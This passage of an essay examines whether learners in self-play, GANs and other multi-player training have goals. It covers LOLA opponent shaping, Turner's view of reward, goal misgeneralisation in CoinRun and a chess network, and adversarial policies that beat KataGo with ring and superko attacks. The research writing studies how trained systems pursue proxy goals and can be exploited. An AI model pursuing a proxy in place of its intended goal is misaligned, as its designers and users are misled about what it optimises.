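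The actor and the critic share a purpose, because better predictions help the actor find reward and a better actor need not make the critic less accurate. Opponents don't share one when it comes to winning, since one side can win only if the other loses. They might still serve some further purpose together, as when an ideal discriminator pushes a GAN's generator towards producing realistic pictures.

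Okasha also distinguishes the goals of organisms from those of natural selection. A biologist may say that a bird is trying to feed its young, or that "Mother Nature" is trying to produce fitter birds. Okasha finds the claim about the bird easier to defend. To have a goal, natural selection would need to move reliably towards something, such as higher average fitness. It may not do so when an organism's success depends on what others in the population do.

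In self-play, the trained policy corresponds to the organism and the training process to natural selection. The fact that AlphaZero plays to win is therefore not evidence that its training was moving towards a goal. In the disc game, each new network beats the one before it, but the sequence of networks goes round in a circle.

Kenton and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They classify the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy it produces. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone changed a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

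The disagreement depends on what kind of change the system has to cope with. A trained chess program can handle a position it has never seen, which is enough to meet the working definition. If someone changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, the frozen program would still play for checkmate, while further training could adapt to the new rule. But Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about training assumes that the process finds a good new policy, which it may not do when self-play cycles.

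### Whether the level is only a choice of description

If one system can be two agents in a detailed model and one in a simpler model, perhaps the number of agents is up to the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices about how to describe it.

They take four commonly proposed requirements for agency and argue that each depends on such a choice. An agent needs a boundary, but we could count a walking stick as part of its user or not. An agent must be the source of its actions, but what we identify as the source depends on the variables in our causal model. It must have a goal, but we could say that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants the room at 20 degrees. It must also adapt, but a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs,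 which we can describe either as adaptation or as one unchanging rule.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables, and give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and accurate readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the model leaves out the accuracy instead.

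Modelling several agents requires further choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two mice that can watch each other while looking for the same cheese. To keep the problem manageable, a researcher has to assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse needs to know which. The paper concludes that goals need not be located inside individual agents, which fits the idea that a whole can have a goal. It recommends using simulations to study how goal-directed behaviour arises from agents' interactions.

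Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. If every frame were equally good, there would indeed be no fact about whether a training run has a goal.

But some frames lead to false predictions. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) points to Dennett's condition that the intentional stance must track real patterns in behaviour, and gives the example of lawyers who relied on a language model for legal citations, wrongly assuming that it "knew" them and so would not invent any. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice.

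By that standard, whether an actor and a critic are "really" one agent or two is an empty question, because the one-agent and two-agent models are both accurate about the changes they cover. The one-agent model is simpler and covers rewiring the lamp or the reward, while the two-agent model also covers tampering with the critic.

It is better to ask whether a pair has a particular goal, because the answer can be wrong even after we have chosen a frame. In the circular game with infinitely small steps, players who start at distance 1 from the centre stay at that distance.
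Staying there is not the pair's goal, though, because after a push to distance 2 the players keep circling at distance 2 instead of returning. By contrast, an exploring actor and critic go back to pressing the button that brings more reward after someone scrambles the critic's predictions.

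## The view that players need not want what their losses measure

The first two views assume that a player wants what its loss measures, so a generator would want to fool the discriminator and a chess network would want to win. On the third view, a player need not want this. We need to test the assumption separately for a player in training and for a trained policy.

### A forecast that never improves

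Each player's step treats the others as fixed, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the gain it can expect on that assumption its profit forecast. If player i moves its parameters by v, the forecast is

v · ∇ᵢπᵢ(w),

which is the slope of its profit in the direction of the move, multiplied by the length of the move. We saw in the circular game that a player can forecast a gain of 1 and then lose 1.

We could treat this as a short-sighted goal, in which the player wants more profit and believes that the others will stay where they are. But the player keeps this belief even after a thousand wrong forecasts. Under Dennett's strategy, we work out what an agent ought to believe given its position, and an agent that had seen the others move a thousand times ought to expect them to move again. To predict the player correctly, we have to give it a belief that no sensible agent would hold, and our only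 reason for choosing that belief is that it reproduces the update rule.

The training program, not the network, computes how small changes to the network's parameters would affect the loss, and then changes them. A generator makes pictures before and after the change, and it doesn't have to represent the loss to do so. This is a good reason to regard the gradient step as a rule that the training program applies from outside.

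### Players that allow for each other's learning

Changing the rule while keeping the losses the same can completely change what the players do. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, study a rule called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Under LOLA, player 1 assumes that player 2 is about to take an ordinary gradient step,

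Δw₂ = −η ∇₂ℓ₂(w₁, w₂).

Player 1 then tries to lower ℓ₁(w₁, w₂ + Δw₂), its loss after that step, instead of its present loss. If each player has one parameter and the step is small, the slope that player 1 follows downhill is approximately

∂ℓ₁/∂w₁ + (∂²ℓ₁/∂w₁∂w₂) Δw₂ + (∂Δw₂/∂w₁)(∂ℓ₁/∂w₂).

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second corrects it for player 2's expected new position. The third measures how player 1's parameter changes player 2's step, and how much that change helps or hurts player 1. This last term pushes player 1's updates toward steering player 2's learning in player 1's favor. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

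In the circular game, player 1's profit is w₁w₂ and it expects player 2 to move by −ηw₁. It therefore climbs w₁w₂ − ηw₁², whose slope is w₂ − 2ηw₁. Player 2's slope is likewise −w₁ − 2ηw₂. The new terms pull both players towards the centre. With a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the squared distance from the centre by about 3 per cent, whereas the ordinary rule increases it by 1 per cent. The losses alone therefore don't determine whether the players spiral inwards or outwards.

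The rule can also determine whether players cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA players learn tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other player does. A rule called LookAhead keeps the second term of the formula but drops the third, and players that use it mostly betray each other.

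Looking further ahead does not always lower a player's loss. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues imagine two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and push on their pedals with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. The squared term penalises them for working against each other, and the other terms reward pedalling forwards. If they start with equal forces, ordinary gradient descent takes them to x + y = 1, where both losses are 0. Under LOLA with a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where both losses are about 0.44. Each rider pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, but neither does. The researchers call this "arrogant" and prove that, at any step size, LOLA can only settle on outcomes that are worse for both riders.

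LOLA fails here because each player assumes the other is an ordinary gradient learner, when the other is also using LOLA. Another rule, stable opponent shaping, reduces the third term when it would oppose LookAhead, and shrinks it toward zero near resting points. Players that use this rule still learn tit-for-tat, and they converge to a stable resting point if they start close enough to it. All these players have the same losses in a given game, so to predict how a player will behave in training, we also need to know its update rule. Once we know the rule, saying that the player wants a lower loss adds little to the prediction.

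### What reward leaves behind in a network

When training stops, the update rule no longer applies, so any goal the trained policy has must come from its parameters. As Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, training searches among possible networks for one with a low loss, and that network may in turn search among possible actions, ranking them by its own standard. A low loss shows that this standard picked good actions in training, but a different standard might have picked the same ones.

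Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward is a signal that changes the network, not a goal. It makes some actions more likely in some situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no established habit of acting to get the button pressed. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care less about rubbish.

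Turner argues that training can favour networks that get a lot of reward without producing networks that want it, because it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the only rewarded object is also the only red one, training also favours networks that reach red objects. Evolution likewise favoured animals that passed on their genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to do so.

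Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a case like this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained agent often ran past it to the end. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. CoinRun has only one player, so this kind of error can occur without an opponent.

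Some theorems guarantee a policy with the highest possible reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in practice. The theorems require the learner to explore every option, whatever its drawbacks. A person who learned this way would have to cross the world to try a drug if taking it was rewarding enough.

In a note added in 2023, Turner says that the post addresses methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a world model to plan. In a LessWrong reply to the question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd argues that capable agents will plan by predicting the reward from each action. Herd expects them to pursue reward more strictly than people do. Herd thinks people turn down rewarding experiences partly because they imagine only a few consequences and average over them badly. Herd presents this as theory and cites no experiment that settles it.

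The same question mentions the writer Gwern's view that many learning algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero is a good example. If its search ran to the end of the game, it would use real results, and errors in the network's forecasts would not matter. But in most positions the search stops much earlier and relies on those forecasts, which may partly track something that usually accompanies winning. So "it wants to win" should predict the program's moves better the more it searches.

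For a board-game program, wanting reward and wanting to win lead to the same moves, since no legal move changes how the computer records the score. The difference matters more for language models, which can take actions outside a game. They are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing reasoning about reward. Turner's post did not analyse the effect of such earlier training.

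### Why the opponent matters

A proxy goal is an outcome that usually accompanies a low loss but is not what the loss measures, such as capturing pieces in a game where only winning counts. There are two reasons to expect self-play to encourage proxies. The network trains only on positions that it and its copy reach, so if both avoid some kind of position, neither learns to play it. Which habits win also depends on the current opponent. Attacking early may earn reward while that opponent defends badly, and the habit may persist after the opponent's defence improves.

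Varied opponents should have the opposite effect. If capturing pieces wins against one opponent and loses against another, a network does better by tracking the win itself. An opponent trained to beat the network should be especially useful, because it gains by finding positions where pursuing the proxy loses the game. Similarly, in the single-player game CoinRun, agents made the mistake less often when some training levels had the coin in other places. However, varied opponents can remove only the proxies they happen to expose.

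### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Self-play can leave serious weaknesses in a Go program unexposed. KataGo, a very strong public Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave the ring open to capture. It still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to positions per move.

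The adversary beats KataGo, which is stronger than any professional, but loses to amateurs. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research had expected such cycles to become less common in games like Go as players improved.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer explains that self-play produces plenty of ordinary races to capture stones but very few ring-shaped groups, and that what the network learns from the races does not carry over well enough to rings.

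Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested another possible cause by replacing KataGo's network, which processes the board through small local windows, with a transformer. The new program was also vulnerable to rings. They suggest that the likely remaining cause is self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a design combining both types of network reduced the existing adversary's success, but resisting an old adversary is a weak test, as Tseng's group found with their own defences.

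Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final defender usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender. It won 81 per cent of games when the defender's search made 512 visits per move, using another version of the ring attack. They note that people find the different versions about equally easy to defend against. All nine earlier adversaries had also used rings, so we can learn little from the experiment about the effect of training against more varied attacks.

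These defeats are consistent with KataGo wanting to win but misjudging rings. A second attack makes misjudgement more plausible. Go has a "superko" rule against repeating an earlier board position. One adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones where this rule stops KataGo from capturing one back. With 512 visits per move, KataGo lost 91 per cent of these games. Its developer found that the network's predictions in such positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, which suggests that the network hasn't learned that the rule matters there. Here a mistaken belief explains the behaviour, and we can check for that belief without relying on the moves it is meant to explain.

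### A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a chess network for something closer to a goal of its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network had learned to imitate searches by an earlier network rather than training on its own games.

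They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one failed, then looked for signs that the stronger network was considering its own next move after the opponent's reply. In one test, they replaced the network's internal numbers for a single square with those from a slightly altered position. The network's preference for the correct first move fell sharply when they did this at the square where the later move would land. In one middle layer, the average reduction in log odds was 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent, compared with 0.55 for the most influential of the squares that played no special part in the puzzle. A simple decoder also identified where the later move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a decoder trained on a random network.

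Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, and chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same kind of network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, though this varies greatly with the position. The loss rewarded only imitation of the search's results, but the trained network does some looking ahead by itself.

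The network can find a move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not, even though the signs of look-ahead were still present. About 87 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

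The researchers suspected that the late layers favoured safety. To test this, they altered the network's internal numbers near the end so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This restored the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles where the network had dropped it. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the change gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the dropped puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average, so training on them would have pushed the network towards the solution rather than the safe moves. Such positions probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned to favour safe play, which usually helps to win ordinary games, even where it conflicts with both winning and the loss. This is good evidence for the third view.

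The case differs from KataGo's trouble with rings. In 97 per cent of the dropped puzzles, the chess network predicts a better result from the position after the correct move than from the position after its own choice, so it can recognise the better outcome. But it doesn't have those two predictions when it chooses, and with enough search the full engine finds the correct move. A preference for safety could also be just a rule of thumb. To call it a goal, we would want to see the network reach safety by unfamiliar routes when the usual ones were blocked, which the experiment did not test.

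### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The measure from MacDermott and colleagues could compare "it wants to win" with "it wants to be safe" numerically. For each proposed utility function, it uses a family of model agents that range from random to perfect. In a single decision, a model agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a),

where a higher β makes the agent choose the best action more reliably. We pick the β that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the actions taken, minus the same average for random guessing.

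Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best model also heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The maximum grows with the number of options, to about 3.4 for a chess position with 30 legal moves, so we can't directly compare scores from different games. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because the best β then halves.

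To apply this to a self-play policy, we would need positions where the best moves for winning and for safety differ, as they do in the dropped puzzles. If safety predicted the policy's moves better than winning did across many new positions of this kind, that would be evidence of a proxy goal. Ordinary positions would not help, since much the same moves are best for both goals. We would also need the expected utility of every move. Nobody can compute this exactly for chess, and errors in a strong engine's estimates would affect the score.

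The measure also doesn't depend on the direction of a preference. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too. In a zero-sum game, "White wins" therefore scores just as highly for a perfect Black player as for a perfect White one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random play.

A system may score low because it lacks the ability or because it lacks the goal. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may have a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. They measured each model's abilities on small tasks, estimated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models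 fell short of the estimate, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

The researchers gave the models their goals, so the test measures how fully a model pursues an assigned goal. It cannot identify a different goal that the model acquired in training. A similar test could detect that the chess network finds sacrifices it doesn't play. Finding out what the network favours instead would take further experiments, like the one that weakened its concern with threats.

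## Whether a system without a common objective can still be aimed at something

If the players in a training run share no objective, it is tempting to conclude that the run as a whole is not heading anywhere. The version of the circular game that spirals inwards shows that this doesn't follow. With the small cost for the size of each player's own parameter, the profits are

π₁ = w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₁², π₂ = −w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₂²,

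with ε a small positive number. The joint update is (w₂ − εw₁, −w₁ − εw₂). The players' effects on each other's slopes are still +1 and −1, so the game fails the symmetry test and has no potential. But the squared distance from the centre now changes at the rate

2w₁(w₂ − εw₁) + 2w₂(−w₁ − εw₂) = −2ε(w₁² + w₂²).

The exchange between the players cancels and only the penalties remain, so the players' distance from the centre shrinks unless they are already there. With ε = 0.1, one lap takes them from distance 1 to about 0.53. If someone pushes them out to distance 2, they spiral in again, unlike the players in the circular game.

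The players approach the equilibrium only if their steps are small enough. A step of size η multiplies their squared distance from it by (1 − ηε)² + η². With ε = 0.1, this factor is 0.990 for a step of 0.1 but 1.031 for a step of 0.3, so the larger step moves the players outwards. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) proves that two parameters of a simple GAN drift outwards at any step size, as in the circular game without costs.

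### Which outcome the players approach

To say that this process has a goal, we need to name an outcome that lets us predict where it goes when circumstances change. Total profit looks promising. The exchange terms cancel in the sum, leaving −(ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²), which rises steadily as the players spiral in, even though neither is trying to raise it.

We can test this by moving the minimum of player 1's penalty from w₁ = 0 to w₁ = 1, which makes the penalty (ε/2)(w₁ − 1)². Total profit is now highest at (1, 0), where it is zero. But players that start there move away, because player 2 gains by lowering w₂ and player 1 then responds. With ε = 0.1, they settle near (0.01, −0.10), where total profit is about −0.05. So the process was not aimed at total profit in the original game either, where the maximum just happened to be at the point where the players settled.

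That destination is the Nash equilibrium. If we predict that the system will go there, we get the right result in both versions of the game, from any starting point. People who think that only the players have goals can reply that we found the equilibrium by looking at the players' profits, so giving the whole system a goal adds nothing. I think this is only partly right. We can use the profits to find the equilibrium but not to tell whether the players will reach it, since the circular game also has an equilibrium that its players never reach.

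### Predictable without settling

Legibility helps to fill this gap. In games of pairwise exchange, changes in the players' expected gains add up. Balduzzi and colleagues use this to prove that, near an equilibrium where each player's own profit has a proper peak, the group's expected gains shrink until the players reach it. With infinitely small steps, this holds for any positive learning rates if we weight the expected gains to match those rates.

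But a legible group may also never settle. In another of their examples, the profits are

π₁ = −|w₁|³/6 + w₁²/2 − w₁w₂, π₂ = −|w₂|³/6 + w₂²/2 + w₁w₂.

The second derivative of each player's profit in its own parameter is 1 − |wᵢ|, so expected gains grow when both parameters lie between −1 and 1 and shrink when both lie outside that range. The players move outwards near the centre and inwards from far away. They end up going round an oval forever, and return to it if pushed off.

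Recovery from a disturbance is a fairly weak test, because it shows only that the process has an attractor, a state or path to which it returns. That path can be a pointless, endless loop around an oval. If we compare the length of a system's rule with the length of a description of where it ends up, the inward spiral is about as goal-directed as a thermostat, since its rule and "it goes to the centre" both fit on one line. In a GAN, the rule involves two networks with millions of parameters, so "it ends up producing pictures like the real ones" would be a much shorter description if it were true of GANs in general.

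### A GAN with a perfect discriminator

The original argument for GANs comes close to proving it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks one score, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x in the real collection, q(x) its probability under the generator, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate that x is real. The score is

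V = Σ p(x) log D(x) + Σ q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

For a fixed generator, we can find the best D(x) one picture at a time. The slope of p log D + q log(1 − D) is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Now let m(x) be the average of p(x) and q(x). The perfect discriminator's output is then p/(2m), and one minus its output is q/(2m). Substituting these into V gives

V = −log 4 + Σ p log(p/m) + Σ q log(q/m).

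Half the sum of the last two terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. So with a perfect discriminator, the generator's loss is a constant plus twice this divergence.

Suppose there are only two pictures. Each makes up half the real collection, but the generator produces the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The perfect discriminator gives the first picture 0.5/1.2 = 0.417 and the second 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The averages m are 0.6 and 0.4, the two sums are 0.0204 and 0.0216, and the divergence is half their total, about 0.021.

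The generator lowers its loss by making the second picture more often, which is the right correction. But while the discriminator stays fixed, the loss is linear in the generator's probabilities, so the generator would keep going until it made only the second picture. It stops at one half only if the discriminator keeps updating. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its best response before every generator step, and if the generator's steps are small and change its distribution directly. Under those conditions there is in effect only one learner, because the discriminator's response is part of the generator's loss.

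If both learn at once, the two-picture GAN becomes another inward spiral. Let a be the generator's excess probability for the first picture, and u the extent to which the discriminator favours that picture over the second (the difference between its two log odds). Suppose that both players adjust these quantities directly, at equal learning rates. For small values and very small steps,

da/dt = u/2, du/dt = −a − u/4.

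Starting from an excess of 0.1 and an impartial discriminator, the generator overshoots the correct mixture and reaches a shortfall of about 0.057 before turning back. The divergence falls to zero, rises, and falls again, with smaller swings each time. The pair converges to the correct mixture even though the divergence doesn't decrease steadily.

### What changes in real training

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that practice differs from their proof. Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would take too much computation, and with finite data it would overfit, so in their experiments they gave it one step for each generator step. Training also adjusts the generator's parameters rather than changing its distribution directly, and the network may be unable to represent the real distribution or may get stuck before reaching it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017)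 therefore describes learning in this game only as something that "resembles" minimising the divergence.

They also recommended a different loss for the generator. When a discriminator is 99 per cent sure that a picture is fake, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's log odds has a magnitude of only 0.01, while the slope of log D is 0.99. A generator that raises log D instead of lowering log(1 − D) therefore gets a signal 99 times as strong when its pictures are this easy to detect. This "non-saturating" loss became standard, but with it the game is no longer zero-sum, and the derivation above no longer describes the generator's loss.

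### Success without descending the divergence

Experiments from 2017 to 2019 suggest that these departures are part of why GANs work. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tried a case in which minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence has to fail. The real data lie along a line, and the generator starts on a parallel line. Because the lines do not overlap, the divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however far apart they are, so there is no gradient for the generator to follow. A GAN with the non-saturating loss still moved its line onto the data, although the fit got worse as the number of dimensions grew.

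If GANs worked by approximating a perfect discriminator, training the discriminator more should improve results. Fedus and colleagues found that 100 discriminator updates per generator update gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10. They conclude that the divergence is useful for describing the equilibrium but of little use for describing how training approaches it.

*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2019) argues that a perfect discriminator would train the generator poorly anyway. With finite data, a flexible enough discriminator can memorise the real pictures and reject everything else, so it gives good and bad generators the same score. Designers can prevent this by requiring the discriminator to give similar outputs for similar pictures, but then they need a measure of similarity. The usual measure compares pixels, and it can change a great deal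 when a picture is warped so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

Their alternative explanation is that learning together creates resting points that neither player would stay at if it learned alone. In their small example, one player chooses x to lower x² + 10xy + y², and the other chooses y to raise it. For any fixed x, the second player can gain without limit by moving y further from zero. Yet with step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, the pair converges to (0, 0), where y has the worst possible value for the second player given that x is zero. With equal step sizes, they would spiral outwards. The losses are the same in both cases, so whether the pair converges here depends on how fast each player learns.

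Schäfer and colleagues looked for this effect in a real GAN. They trained it on handwritten digits until it made good images, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, whose loss soon fell almost to zero. When both networks kept learning from the same point, the losses and image quality stayed fairly stable, though training would eventually have diverged. The generator's continued learning was evidently holding the discriminator back. This supports their explanation of why the GAN stayed where it was, but not their further hypothesis that generators at such points are good because discriminators most quickly spot the flaws that people notice.

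Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether the circling seen in toy games also occurs in practice. They trained two kinds of GAN on simple numerical data, handwritten digits and small photographs, and computed how the joint update changes around the best parameters found. All the GANs showed rotation. Most had reached a point that attracts the players from nearby, but in every case the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum. Its loss fell in some directions and rose in others, so it could have improved if the discriminator had stayed fixed.

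Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle. The ball rolls off a stationary saddle but stays in the middle if the saddle turns fast enough. In a GAN, the discriminator turns the saddle by responding to the generator's moves. Unlike the inward spiral, these GANs therefore do not go to a Nash equilibrium, but they still make good pictures. This makes it harder to explain the outcome by saying that each player gets the best it can.

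### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used small pictures and training methods that have since improved. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that GANs need not be hard to train. In their system, R3GAN, the discriminator judges each generated picture relative to a real one, which discourages the generator from making only a few kinds of picture. Two penalties, one on real pictures and one on generated ones, keep the discriminator's output from changing steeply as a picture changes.

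The penalties work much like the costs in the inward-spiralling game. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator's output should be flat, because any remaining slope would push the generator away again. Huang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the players converge with either penalty if they start close enough to the equilibrium and take small enough steps. They also prove that training without a penalty does not always converge.

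A convergence guarantee that holds only near the equilibrium proved too weak. On a test collection with 1,000 equally common kinds of picture, training with the penalty on real pictures alone soon diverged, although the theorem covers that case. With penalties on both real and generated pictures, R3GAN produced all 1,000 kinds. A classic GAN loss with the same two penalties was also stable but produced only 693.

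R3GAN also did well on the usual measure of picture quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of an image classifier's representations of real and generated pictures. Lower scores are better. On faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. On small ImageNet pictures, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, while EDM, a diffusion model that builds pictures gradually, scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating pictures from text.

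Later papers use R3GAN or extend GANs in other ways. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate embryo images, citing its stability. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) builds both networks from transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) notes that GANs have often scaled less well than competing methods but finds transformer GANs efficient and competitive. *ROAD* (2026) applies adversarial training to distillation, in which a fast one-step model learns from a slower one.

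A competing paper, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), takes the opposite approach to one-step generation. It bases training on a gradient flow, which by definition decreases a single function of the generator's distribution. In May 2026 its method set a record for one-step generation of larger ImageNet pictures, with an FID of 1.29. Designers can get good pictures with or without a common objective.

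### Players that compute principal components

Success is hard to define exactly in a GAN, but principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, has a known right answer. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. *EigenGame* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) turns this calculation into a game with one player for each component.

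Each player controls a direction vᵢ of length 1. Its utility is the variation it captures, minus a penalty for overlapping with the players before it. If M is the table of the data's variances and covariances, player 2's utility is

u₂ = v₂ᵀMv₂ − (v₂ᵀMv₁)² / (v₁ᵀMv₁).

Player 1 has no penalty. Gemp and colleagues prove that the principal components are the only strict Nash equilibrium, apart from reversing a direction, if the components capture different, positive amounts of variation.

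This game has no potential, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose that the data have variance 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the players' directions make angles a and b with the horizontal. Then

u₁ = 1 + 2cos²a, u₂ = 3 sin²(b − a) / (1 + 2cos²a).

Player 1 does best at a = 0, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 does best at right angles to player 1. At the solution, turning player 1 changes the slope that player 2 climbs by 2 per radian, but turning player 2 doesn't change player 1's slope. The game therefore fails the symmetry test, and no positive weights can make the two effects equal.

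Maximising total variance, the obvious common objective, would not pick out the principal components here, because any two directions at right angles capture a total of 4. Gemp and colleagues also tried removing the order of the players, so that each is penalised for overlapping with every other. If we also leave out the division in the penalty, each pair's penalty is the same for both players, and the game has a potential. On test data with 50 dimensions, that version found at most five components in sequence, while the version with the division but no order found one.

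In the 2020 convergence proof, the players learn one after another. *EigenGame Unloaded* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) proves that with a modified update, all the players can learn at once from small samples of the data and still converge to the principal components with probability 1, provided the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Away from the solution, the modified update is not even the gradient of each player's own utility. The method recovered 256 components from 14 billion data points in under three hours.

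### The aim of the process or of its designers

EigenGame is a clear case of a joint process that reliably reaches a specific outcome without a common objective. But it does so because its designers wanted that outcome. In the 2021 version, they first worked out an update that would lead to the principal components, then used the stop_gradient instruction to construct a utility that matched it. They doubt that anyone would have come up with that utility independently. Huang and colleagues likewise chose their penalties so that a generator that matched the data would stay there. Perhaps, then, only the designers have the goal, and the game is a tool for reaching it.

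I think a system like EigenGame can carry out its designers' aim and also be aimed at something itself. The designers are the reason the process leads to the principal components, but it gets there without anyone intervening. If someone turns every player to a random direction, the players will find the components again, and if someone replaces the data, they will find the components of the new data. Similarly, a thermostat does what its designer wanted, but it brings the room back to 20 degrees without the designer's help.

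To tell the two aims apart, we need a case where they conflict. Suppose a GAN's designers want clean pictures but haven't noticed that every photograph in the training collection has a watermark. The theory predicts that the generator will learn to add the watermark, because the discriminator would easily detect pictures without one. If someone removed the watermark by editing the generator's output layer by hand, further training should put it back. We would then predict the run better by assuming that the generator makes pictures that match the training collection than by assuming that it makes the pictures its designers want.

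Designers' measures can also improve when the results are no closer to what the designers want. Some GANs use a discriminator that has already learned to classify ImageNet pictures. Huang and colleagues explain that this can improve FID, which relies on a similar classifier, without making the pictures look better to people.

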